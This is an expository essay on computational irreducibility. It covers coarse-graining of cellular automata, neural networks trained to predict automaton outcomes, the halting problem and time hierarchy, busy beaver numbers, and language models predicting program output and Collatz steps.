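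Hashlife gains little speed while a pattern is still changing irregularly. There are 2⁶⁴ possible 8 × 8 blocks, and a disordered region keeps producing new ones, so the program spends time storing results that it rarely reuses. Rokicki found that on most patterns Hashlife is slower than ordinary code during this early period. If the disorder never settled, Hashlife might never catch up.

This is consistent with P-completeness, which allows many starting patterns to be easy to predict. Hashlife can speed up a computer built inside Life because the computer's gliders and gates repeat. But if the computer's data keep changing without repeating, Hashlife still has to follow the computation.

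### Coarse-graining: asking for less detail

Hashlife gives the exact state of every cell. A forecaster who can accept less detail may have a shortcut even when blocks do not repeat. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 two-colour nearest-neighbour rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004).

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a label, with some different blocks sharing a label. They then looked for a simple rule that predicts the labels N steps later from the current labels alone. If swapping one block for another with the same label could change a later label, no rule could predict the later labels from the current ones, and the researchers had to try another labelling or block size.

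Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it has a simple coarse version. Take blocks of three cells, and label a block 1 if all three are black and 0 otherwise. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine in a row three steps earlier. So a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are all black now. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so we can calculate from a region's length when it will disappear.

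Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus their mirror images and colour-reversed forms. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether the search had not gone far enough. Their map of which two-colour rules simplify to which others covers blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended that search to blocks of seven and found 56 more simplifications, all with blocks of five or six cells. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, found that the share of rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size.

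The count of 240 makes prediction look easier than it is, because a coarse version can be almost as complicated as the original. For Rule 110 with blocks of six cells, the simplest coarse rule Israeli and Goldenfeld report has 63 labels for the 64 possible blocks. With blocks of eleven cells, they removed 463 of the 2,048 labels, about 23%.

Rule 110 also has a coarse version that is trivial to predict. In this version, a block of five cells gets the label 1 if it reads 01010, and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces that block, so every label is 0 after the first step. The coarse version correctly predicts only that 01010 will not appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial, but they present it as an irreducible system with a predictable coarse description. They conclude that Rule 110 is irreducible because it is universal, but universality does not imply irreducibility. Song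 and Grochow point out that every simplification of this type only marks a pattern that the automaton never produces.

Some coarse versions discard only details that don't affect what happens later. Others, including the one for Rule 146, discard differences that do affect later cells, sometimes a growing number of them. The labels remain predictable because these effects never change which blocks are entirely black. But the coarse rule can't predict smaller features, such as whether a particular cell will be black. The questions a forecaster wants answered may not have a coarse rule.

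Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. They conclude that complex physical systems can be predictable when people want only coarse information. The example of Rule 146 supports this conclusion, but the Rule 110 example gives it little support.

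### How common irreducibility is

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of the Principle of Computational Equivalence, his conjecture that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. Rule 110 is the best evidence for this conjecture among the simplest automata. It is one of only 256 rules of its kind and nobody designed it to compute, yet it can run any program. If this ability can appear in so small a set of rules, it may well be common in larger sets and in nature.

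Universality does not prove irreducibility, because a universal system that takes many steps to simulate each step of another computation could still have an enormous shortcut. Universality also concerns what a system can do from at least one starting state, while a forecaster usually has a starting state that nobody designed.

Complicated behaviour is not a reliable sign of irreducibility either. Rule 90 produces rows that look random at every step when it starts from a random row. Yet when t is a power of two, the colour of a cell t steps ahead is the XOR of two starting cells, the ones t places to its left and right. The principle can allow for such exceptions, since it covers only "almost all" systems, but then we can't use it to determine whether Rule 30 is an exception too.

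In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that even if irreducibility were common, it would not make a system unpredictable, because it rules out only predictions that must cover every case, extend over infinite time, or be perfectly precise. If irreducibility is based on the halting problem, it means only that no single method works for every case, and several methods together could still cover most cases. If it is defined by how computing time grows, as in Zwirn's definition, it guarantees unpredictability only as the number of steps goes to infinity. And if prediction is hard in the way that scheduling and route planning are hard, approximate answers may be easy to find.

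Scientists do not usually require any of these. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which measures probability forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (confident and always wrong). Two forecasters each get six out of ten rainy days right. One is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, while the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66. Both scores are imperfect but far from the worst possible, so there is a wide range between perfect prediction and no prediction.

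This is a good reply to anyone who infers from irreducibility that nothing about a system can be predicted. But a system may allow little prediction within that range. A forecaster who gives every cell in Rule 30's centre column a 50% chance of being black gets a Brier score of 0.5, and nobody knows a method that does noticeably better on distant cells with little computation. P-completeness applies to a yes-or-no question about one cell after a finite number of steps, so it doesn't depend on infinite time or great precision either.

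Even very coarse questions can be hard, such as whether a finite pattern in Life Without Death will grow forever. Griffeath and Moore prove that answering this question is at least as hard as any problem in P. The answer can depend on the output of a circuit, because a single escaping ladder is enough to make the pattern grow forever. As with Rule 110, the proof uses carefully designed starting patterns.

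## Neural networks asked to predict where an automaton will end up

When an automaton's starting patterns are random rather than designed, researchers can test its predictability by running it many times, training models on the results, and checking whether the models can predict from a new starting pattern how the run will end. Lars Koopmans, Elinor Kay and Hyun Youk of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign did this in 2026 with an automaton that imitates signalling between living cells.

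### Signalling cells with three possible endings

The automaton has 196 cells on a 14 by 14 lattice that wraps around at its edges. Each cell releases two kinds of molecule, each at a low or a high rate, so a cell has four possible states. At every step, it senses how much of each molecule reaches it from all the cells, with nearer cells counting for more, and changes state depending on whether the amounts exceed fixed thresholds. All cells update simultaneously and deterministically. About 91% of the time, a cell moves to the next state in a fixed cycle of four, and otherwise it almost always stays the same.

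From a disordered start, the cells always end up in one of three patterns: a fixed arrangement, straight traveling waves, or spiral traveling waves. Reaching the final pattern takes from hundreds to tens of thousands of steps.

The ending can depend on a single cell in the starting pattern. The researchers took a pattern that became static after 1,730 steps and changed one cell at a time. With 196 cells and three other states for each, there are 588 possible changes. The run still ended static after 51% of them, but 26% led to spirals and 23% to straight waves.

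For the prediction test, they ran the automaton a million times from random starts. They used up to 850,000 runs for training, 50,000 for tuning and 100,000 for the final test. The models saw only the starting pattern and had to answer a very coarse question: would the run end static or moving? The researchers tried six kinds of model:

- logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each cell
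- three kinds of decision-tree ensemble
- a fully connected neural network
- a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns anywhere on the lattice

About 27% of the runs ended static, so a model could be right 73% of the time by always answering "moving". The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for static and moving endings and gives that strategy 50%. Every model scored about 50%, and more training data made no difference.

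### How the ending becomes readable

The researchers did find signs of how the run would end, but only later in the run. They drew the four states as arrows pointing right, up, left and down. Disordered starts soon produce vortices, small regions around which the arrows turn through a full circle, clockwise or anticlockwise. Because the lattice wraps around, the two kinds always occur in equal numbers.

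The vortices form within about 20 steps and then wander. When a clockwise and an anticlockwise vortex come within about two cells of each other, they merge and disappear, and no new ones form. If a pair survives, the run ends in spirals. Otherwise it ends in a static state or in straight waves, typically about 100 steps after the last pair disappears.

The vortices move much like particles on a random walk. A model of random walkers that vanish on contact reproduces how the average time until the last pair disappears grows with lattice size, so one can estimate how long runs usually last without simulating any cells. The vortices are a coarse description, like the block labels in Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining, but the random-walk model gives only their statistics and can't predict how a particular run will end.

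The paths between the last two vortices give a better sign. For each of the four states, a path of cells in that state usually connects the pair, and some of these paths belong to loops that wrap around the lattice. The researchers counted these looped paths on a larger lattice, 26 by 26. While one pair remains, the count fluctuates around one. It falls to zero hundreds of steps before the vortices disappear in runs that will end static, but only tens of steps before in runs that will end in straight waves. Someone who follows the count over the latest 100 steps can therefore tell that the vortices are about to disappear and which ending will follow.

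Spirals give no such warning. The count stays near one until the spiral forms, but it also stays near one for a long time in runs that end differently. An observer who sees no decline can't tell whether the vortices will survive or the decline hasn't started yet.

The researchers also lined up 2,000 runs at their endings and compared the total size of the vortex cores (the cells at the centres of the vortices) at each step. Over the last 20 steps, the runs produced only 180 different sequences of sizes, and each sequence always led to the same kind of ending. These sequences are less useful for forecasting, because lining up the runs requires knowing when each one ends.

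### Hard to learn or hard to compute

Koopmans, Kay and Youk argue that the ending cannot be read from the starting pattern because the structures that determine it have not formed yet, and that a lack of data or model capacity does not explain the failed predictions. They do not claim to have shown that their automaton is computationally irreducible. As evidence, they note that signs of the ending appear later, but they found those signs by tracking vortices and comparing runs, not with the models that had failed. The starting pattern also completely fixes the ending, which anyone can find by running the automaton. The models may have failed because the relation between start and ending is hard to learn, even if a short calculation could give the answer.

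Parity is a simple example of a function that is quick to compute but hard to learn. The parity of a row of black and white cells is whether the number of black cells is odd or even. A computer with enough processors can find the parity of 196 cells in eight rounds by combining them in pairs with XOR. Parity is hard to learn because changing any one cell reverses the answer, and in a random row, knowing 195 of the cells doesn't help predict it.

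The sensitivity of the signalling cells to single changes is therefore not evidence against a shortcut, since parity is even more sensitive. The researchers also measured how much each cell's starting state reveals about the ending, and detected nothing. Parity would give the same result. The measurement was very unlikely to find anything, because every cell follows the same rule on a lattice without edges, so no position is special, and all the starts contained nearly the same mix of states. Logistic regression had almost no chance of succeeding for the same reason.

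Predicting a cell's colour at a distant step can also be a parity problem. Rule 102, under which each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its right neighbour, has a shortcut like Rule 90's. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a formula by which a cell's colour after 1,024 steps is the XOR of two starting cells 1,024 places apart, while direct simulation would take 524,800 cell updates. A model that learns from examples has to discover which two cells matter, although neither one alone helps predict the colour.

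A neural network can learn a computationally hard rule more easily than a computationally easy one. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on Rules 110, 90 and 150, with the same format and settings. The networks learned Rule 110 quickly, although predicting it far ahead is P-complete. Rule 150 has an easy shortcut, but the networks rarely mastered it within the training budget.

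So and colleagues attribute the difference largely to whether knowing only some of the input cells gives a clue to the result. Under Rule 110, a cell whose right neighbour is black will be black at the next step in three cases out of four, so a network can start from that tendency and refine it. Rule 150 takes the XOR of three cells, so knowing one or two of them gives no clue. Rule 90 also lacks single-cell clues. When the researchers biased the Rule 90 training data to create such clues, the networks learned faster, even when tested on unbiased rows.

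The type of model and its training also matter. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) hid one of the eight entries in Rule 150's table during training. Methods that predict from similar cases must then get the hidden entry wrong, because its closest neighbours in the table all have the opposite answer. Gray proves this for several such methods, including random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. A two-layer transformer recovered the entry in 8 of 80 training runs at first, and more often with longer training.

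The networks had to train through several steps, so that a wrong value for the hidden entry would cause visible errors in later steps. With a wider rule that had 8 of its 32 entries hidden, all ten networks succeeded when trained through four steps, and none did when trained on only one.

Three of the six kinds of model in the signalling-cell study were ensembles of decision trees. A useful control would be to train all six on the parity of 196 cells, which is easy to compute directly. If they failed at that too, their failure on the signalling cells would be weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

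### Learning a single step

Networks can learn an automaton's rule well when they have to predict only the next step. In *AutomataGPT*, Berkovich, David and Buehler (2025) trained a transformer on about a million runs of 100 two-dimensional rules. On rules not in its training data, it predicted the whole next grid correctly 98.5% of the time.

Small errors matter more when each prediction becomes the input to the next. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, gave networks eight frames of an 8 by 8 grid under an unfamiliar rule. The networks had to predict the next eight frames, which contain 512 cells. A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right, but it got all 512 right in only 18.9% of its predictions. If errors were independent, a network that got 99.9% of cells right would still make a mistake in about two out of five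 predictions.

The same network ran the Game of Life perfectly when trained on that rule alone. With new rules, it had difficulty matching each situation to what followed it one frame later. Guo and Liu fixed this with a design that processes two adjacent frames together. It completed 99.7% of the continuations with less than a sixth as many adjustable weights. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) got two-layer transformers to continue unfamiliar rules almost perfectly. The first layer collects the cells around the one to be predicted. The second finds earlier places where the same arrangement occurred and copies what came next.

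These networks produce a long forecast by predicting one frame after another, just as a simulation does. Guo and Liu also tested diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually refine all eight future frames together. On the Game of Life, one such model completed 42.2% of the continuations this way, and 99.9% with the same weights when it had to finish each frame before starting the next.

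### Asking for several steps at once

Accuracy falls quickly when a network has to predict a later row without producing the rows in between. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tested this with rows of 20 cells under rules in which a cell's next colour depends on five cells. The network saw ten successive rows and had to work out a rule it had not trained on. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeats the test with a different four-layer transformer and a stricter measure, the share of rows with every cell correct.

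| Steps ahead | Cells correct, rule hidden (Burtsev) | Cells correct, rule given (Burtsev) | Whole rows correct, rule hidden (*Beyond Memorization*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | nearly 100% | 40% |
| 3 | below 75% | about 75% | below 25% |
| 4 | below 75% | about 75% | below 25% |

Accuracy also fell at three steps when the network had the rule as an input, so finding the rule was only part of the difficulty. More layers helped. When Burtsev trained networks to predict all four future rows together, they needed about 2 layers for one step, 4 for two, 7 for three and 10 for four. One would expect this if the layers carried out the steps in order.

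The results in *Beyond Memorization* are less encouraging. Three-step predictions improved as layers were added, up to about 12, but four-step predictions were still poor with 16. Making the layers wider barely helped. The two experiments differ in network size, training task and measure of success, so they don't establish a fixed number of layers per step.

A network with enough layers may also fail to learn what it could compute. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) gives a design that can compute n steps of Life with 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights, so three steps need 7 layers and 71 weights. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports training networks of about this minimal size, none of which learned three or more steps. This was true both of networks with separate layers for each step and of a one-step network that fed its output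 back into itself. Theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers concern what such networks can compute, so they don't explain why these networks failed to learn something they could compute.

*Beyond Memorization* also compares ways to give a four-layer transformer more serial steps. Letting it reuse its layers a variable number of times improved two-step predictions but not three- or four-step ones. Letting it write intermediate text, with a reward only for the final answer, enabled it to predict up to three steps ahead. Training it to write out each intermediate row worked best, with over 90% of rows correct at up to four steps.

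The researchers gave language models a similar puzzle in words, about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that reasons in writing, predicted 72% of rounds correctly one step ahead and 69% four steps ahead. Accuracy fell so little with the extra steps that the model's main difficulty was probably finding the rule rather than applying it repeatedly. In a harder version with 20 friends and a wider rule, no model tested got more than 10% right.

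### Networks that repeat a step

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more serial steps without more weights. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained such networks on Rule 30, with one pass through the block for each step of the automaton. Training covered 1 to 12 steps, and the networks received feedback only on the final row. They then ran the loop for longer to see whether the networks would keep following the rule.

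Plain loops kept at least 95% of their 64-cell rows entirely correct only until between step 18 and step 31. The block adds its result to the numbers carried over from the previous pass, so small errors in those numbers can persist. Multiplying the carried numbers by 0.9 on each pass, a form of decay, shrinks old errors and was enough to fix this. Six designs with some form of decay were still nearly perfect at step 60 in all 30 training runs, and in 29 of those runs more than half the rows were still correct at step 1,000. But a seventh design, which combined decay with a learned gate, was still accurate at step 60 in only two of five runs.

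These networks learned to simulate Rule 30 from examples that showed only the starting and final rows. Predicting 60 steps ahead still took 60 passes, so they did not find a shortcut.

Koopmans, Kay and Youk did not test looped or recurrent networks, transformers, or models that write out intermediate states. A looped network might well learn their automaton's rule from successive frames and predict the ending correctly by running that rule, but it would need as many passes as the automaton takes steps. To show that a shortcut exists, a network would have to succeed with far fewer passes. The networks in the study could have shown this, because they had only a few layers in which to predict an outcome that could be thousands of steps away. Their failure makes a shortcut that is easy to learn from the starting pattern unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against one that is hard to learn.

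The search could also begin after the first 20 steps, which take little computation to simulate. By then the vortices have formed, and a model given their positions and the states of the cells could try to predict whether the last pair will meet. On a 20 by 20 lattice, the length of the run depends almost entirely on when the last pair disappears, so a successful prediction at step 20 could save thousands of steps.

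## Predicting what an arbitrary program will do

A network trained on one automaton may find a shortcut that works only for that automaton. A predictor that accepted any program would be far more useful, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The same argument with a time limit shows that no predictor can be right about every program and also be much faster than running the program.

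### Turing's halting argument

Suppose someone has a program called Halts. It takes the text of any program and an input, and it always correctly answers whether the program would eventually stop on that input. One can then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's text and works as follows:

1. It uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
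2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops at once if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Either way the prediction is wrong, so Halts can't exist.

Halts would fail on Contrary in the same way no matter how it worked, whether it simulated the program, searched for proofs or used a neural network.

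### The argument with a time limit

Running a program for T steps always reveals what it will have printed by then. A small change to Turing's argument shows that no general method can be much faster.

Suppose a predictor called Fast takes a program's text, an input and a number T. It correctly answers whether the program will have printed "yes" by step T, and it needs at most T/100 steps to do so. A new version of Contrary takes a program's text and a number T:

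1. It asks Fast whether that program, with its own text and T as input, will have printed "yes" by step T.
2. If Fast answers that it will, Contrary prints "no" and stops.
3. If Fast answers that it won't, Contrary prints "yes" and stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text with T equal to a million, Fast answers within 10,000 steps, and copying the text and reversing the answer might take a few thousand more. So Contrary finishes long before step one million and does the opposite of what Fast predicted. The contradiction disappears if Fast takes more than T steps, because Contrary then hasn't printed anything by step T.

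A predictor that is right about every program therefore needs roughly T steps. Simulation comes close to this limit, since a universal Turing machine can simulate T steps of any program in about T log T steps. Together these two facts imply that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. For example, Turing machines can solve some problems in n³ steps that none of them can solve in n².

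Contrary is easy to predict, and the theorem doesn't imply otherwise. Contrary stops after some 10,000 steps, so one can run it, or run Fast on it and reverse the answer. The designer of Fast could also add a special case for Contrary, but the improved predictor would then be wrong about a different program, built from that predictor in the same way.

The theorem gives one program whose output no much faster program can match on every input. This program takes another program's text as input, runs that program on that text for a set time, and outputs the opposite answer. But to show that a faster program fails, the proof uses inputs that contain the faster program's own text. The proof leaves open whether most programs are hard to predict, and it can't be applied to a particular program such as Rule 30 started from one black cell.

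### How often a predictor fails on small programs

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, looked for shortcuts in very small programs. They ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines of one type with three states and two symbols on the inputs 0 to 20, for at most 1,000 steps per run. When a machine finished on only some of the inputs, they tried to fill in the missing outputs, running times and memory use with a Mathematica function that fits a rule to a sequence.

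The researchers checked the predictor on 1,684 cases against runs of up to two million steps. After they improved it once, it failed on eight cases, or 0.47%. Those eight machines used the most time and memory, and the slowest took 894,481,409 steps.

This is some evidence that most very small programs are easy to predict. But three-state machines mostly do simple things, so the result is little evidence about the programs people write. The eight failures are also weak evidence of irreducibility. One of the output sequences the predictor failed on begins 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223. Every second listed term is twice the previous term plus one, so the sequence has at least some regularity that the predictor couldn't use.

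### Speed-ups that work for every program

The time hierarchy theorem limits how fast a single processor can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Using more processors can reduce the number of rounds, and a method like the lookup table for Rule 30 reduces it to about √T for any Turing machine that runs for T steps.

A run of T steps can be divided into stretches of b steps. The machine's head can move at most b cells during a stretch, so the result depends only on the machine's state and the cells within b places of the head at the start. If each possible combination of these has its own processor, the processors can simulate b steps in parallel and produce a table of results in b rounds. The run then needs one lookup per stretch, or T/b in total. The sum of b and T/b is smallest when b is √T.

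For a run of a million steps, b is 1,000, so about 2,000 rounds replace the million steps. But the table has to cover every colouring of 2,001 cells, which requires more than 10⁶⁰⁰ processors, and the figure of 2,000 rounds again depends on counting each lookup as a single step.

Tompa and Dymond (1985), in *Speedups of deterministic machines by synchronous parallel machines*, presented several speed-ups that need exponentially many processors. They asked what speed-up was possible if the number of processors grew only as a fixed power of T, the number of steps to be simulated. Ryan Williams gave a partial answer in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, which shows that a circuit with about d layers can simulate T steps if it has roughly 2^(T/d) gates, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. Setting d to √T again requires an impossible number of gates. With a polynomial number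 of gates, d is about T/log T.

For a million steps, the version with a polynomial number of gates reduces the serial depth by a factor of about 20, ignoring constant factors. It is therefore too strong to claim that some process needs all T of its steps in order, but these methods don't make long computations short.

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any t-step computation on a Turing machine with several tapes can be repeated using only about √(t log t) memory cells. For a trillion steps, this is about six million cells, ignoring constants. The best earlier general method, from the 1970s, needed about t/log t cells, or 25 billion.

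The method divides the run into blocks of b steps. The result of each block depends on those of a few earlier blocks, so the whole computation forms a tree, with the last block at the top and the blocks it depends on below. Storing one result for each level of the tree would save no memory, because there are about t/b levels and each result takes about b cells, for a total of about t cells. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to reuse the same working memory at every level, with only a little extra for each. Williams chose b so that the shared memory and the extra memory were about equal.

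This method saves memory but takes far more steps than ordinary simulation, because it computes the same blocks many times. The work for one block grows exponentially with b, which is in the millions in the trillion-step example. So a predictor doesn't have to store all the intermediate results, but with this method it still has to compute them.

Some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them can be replaced by a significantly faster one. Manuel Blum proved this, and Zenil and colleagues discuss his theorem. It complicates definitions that compare a predictor with the fastest simulation, such as Zwirn and Delahaye's. The examples are artificial, however, and the theorem gives no general way to find the faster programs.

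### Busy beavers

Although no method can settle the halting problem for every program, mathematicians have tried to determine the behaviour of every Turing machine of a given size.

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, when started on a tape of 0s. Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, and any machine still running after that would never halt.

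The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. In 2024 an online collaboration completed a proof that it is and checked it with the proof assistant Coq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the proof.

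The winning machine has the following instructions. For example, when it reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 1, moves one cell right and goes into state B.

| State | On a 0 | On a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, B | write 1, left, C |
| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, B |
| C | write 1, right, D | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 1, left, A | write 1, left, D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, A |

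One can predict this machine without following its 47 million steps. Suppose it is in state A, on the 0 just to the left of a block of n 1s, with 0s everywhere else. It writes a 1, runs to the right end of the block, adds three more 1s and turns back. On the way back, it cycles through states A, C and E, changing state at each cell. It crosses n + 3 cells, so its state when it reaches the 0 beyond the left end depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 3. If the remainder is 2, it is in state E and halts.

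Otherwise the machine makes more passes, and ends up in state A to the left of a single, longer block. The results are:

- a block of 3k ones becomes a block of 5k + 6
- a block of 3k + 1 ones becomes a block of 5k + 9
- from a block of 3k + 2 ones, the machine halts

These rules cover infinitely many configurations. The empty tape counts as a block of length 0, so the lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last of these leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. Each rule also has a formula for the number of steps it replaces, which is 5k² + 19k + 15 for the first rule. Adding the steps for all 15 lengths gives 47,176,870.

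This shortcut saves many steps, because each use of a rule makes the block about five thirds as long and replaces a number of steps that grows as the square of the block's length. But one still has to apply the rules in order, finding the remainder each time, and this much shorter process may have no shortcut of its own.

### Proving that a machine never halts

To establish BB(5), the collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The halting ones were easy to simulate, since none runs for more than about 47 million steps. For most of the others, the proof uses a form of coarse description. It identifies a set of configurations that the machine starts in, cannot leave, and cannot halt in. This shows that the machine runs forever without simulating it step by step. One technique of this kind settled more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that don't simply loop.

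Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves irregularly for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then repeats a cycle forever. No computer could run that many steps one by one, so the proof had to skip almost all of them.

Larger machines can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks even numbers above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but nobody can prove this from the axioms.

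### Six-state machines

Some six-state Turing machines halt only after more steps than any computer could run. In 2010 the longest known run had about 10^36,534 steps. Aaronson recounts in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that in 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑15 steps before halting. The notation 10↑↑15 means a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Even 10↑↑3, a tower of three, is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

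The current record, from June 2025, is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1. The expression is evaluated from right to left, so 10↑↑8.1 is a tower of about eight 10s, its value is the height of the next tower, and that tower's value is the height of the last. Such numbers would be physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

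People can still prove that these machines halt, with rules like those for the five-state winner. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page on the collaboration's wiki, explains that for Kropitz's machine, a simulator has to apply such rules 15 times and find remainders on division by 3. The numbers are too large to write down, but their remainders are not hard to find. For instance, the remainders of powers of 2 on division by 7 repeat in the order 1, 2, 4, so the remainder of 2ᴺ depends only on the remainder of N on division by 3. If N is itself a huge power, the same method works on its exponent, then on that exponent's exponent, and so on.

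No such method has settled whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts. Its behaviour also reduces to a simple rule on whole numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each number x is followed by 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

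The machine almost certainly never halts. Its halting rule can be described with a score that starts at zero, gains two points for each even number and loses one for each odd number. The machine halts if the score falls below zero. If each number is equally likely to be even or odd, independently of the others, the score rises by half a point per number on average. The chance that it ever falls one point below its current value is about 0.618, so the chance that it ever falls N points below is about 0.618ᴺ. Blanchard and colleagues give the probability of halting as 0.618 to the power 1,073,720,885, which has more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point.

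A forecaster can therefore be practically certain that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has proved it. The estimate assumes that the sequence behaves randomly, and similar estimates have been wrong about other machines. On 30 October 2026, Antihydra was one of 608 unsolved six-state machines on bbchallenge's main list, which counts equivalent machines only once. The collaboration had already simulated all 608 for at least 10 trillion steps, and AI had helped to settle many of the machines recently removed from the list.

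Even a probabilistic forecast leaves the outcome uncertain for one of the unsolved machines. It has an estimated chance of about three in five of settling into a repeating pattern and two in five of halting, although its starting point and rules are completely known and involve no randomness.

### Language models asked for a program's output

People now also ask language models to predict a program's output without running it. *ReMind* (2025) describes this task as acting like an interpreter, where the model has to work out the exact output for a given input by reasoning. According to *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), CRUXEval was the first comprehensive test of this ability. In it, models have to predict a program's output from a given input, and also find an input that would produce a given output.

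Models still make mistakes when they predict what a program will do without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested them on 400 cases in October 2026. It asked for the final output and the program's state at a checkpoint, and found weaknesses in predicting both. A wrong answer doesn't show what caused it. The model may have misread the program, lost track of a variable or stepped through a loop too few times.

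Several methods for improving these predictions make the model better at simulating the program but don't give it a shortcut. One trains models on records of what programs did at each step, and another gives the model a scratchpad for tracking variables. Similarly, in the experiments on automata, networks predicted later rows best when they wrote out every row in between.

### What transformers learned about the Collatz sequence

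*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) examines in detail how networks fail at a calculation with loops, the Collatz sequence. In this sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to 2⁷¹.

The researchers trained small transformers to make a "long step". This starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves it until it is odd again. From 7, the sequence goes 11, 17, 26, 13, so the long step leads from 7 to 13. It uses the odd rule three times and the even rule once. If the first loop runs k times and the second runs j times, the result is

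((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ʲ.

For n = 7, this is (27 − 1)/2 = 13. The formula is a shortcut once k and j are known, and both can be read from the binary digits of n. The number of 1s at the right-hand end is k, so for 7, which is 111 in binary, k is 3. To find j, one compares the last digits with a fixed repeating pattern that depends on k.

The researchers trained 56 networks, each with numbers written in a different base from 2 to 57. They trained each one on about 300 million examples, with starting numbers up to a trillion. The best networks, in bases 16, 24 and 32, gave exactly the right answer 99.7% of the time. The base 11 network's answers were correct 37% of the time, and the base 3 network's were correct 25% of the time.

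Accuracy rose in jumps, first to 25%, then to about 37%, 55% and 71%, and these levels were the same in different bases. At each jump, the network learned a new combination of the loop lengths k and j. One quarter of odd numbers have k and j both equal to 1, and the base 3 network learned only these. The base 11 network also learned the case where k is 2 and j is 1, which covers another eighth. Each network was almost always right on the combinations it had learned, and right less than 1% of the time on the rest.

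The wrong answers were also systematic. In over 90% of failures, the network did the correct arithmetic but repeated it the wrong number of times. For example, the sequence from 5 goes 8, 4, 2, 1, so the correct answer is 1. A network that has learned to halve only once here would stop at 4. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer times a small power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8.

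Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learned the arithmetic easily but had difficulty learning the loop lengths. In bases such as 16 and 32, the last few digits of a number determine its last binary digits, which give the loop lengths, while in an odd base every digit affects those binary digits. The networks' success therefore depended heavily on the base in which the numbers were written, although the calculation was the same.

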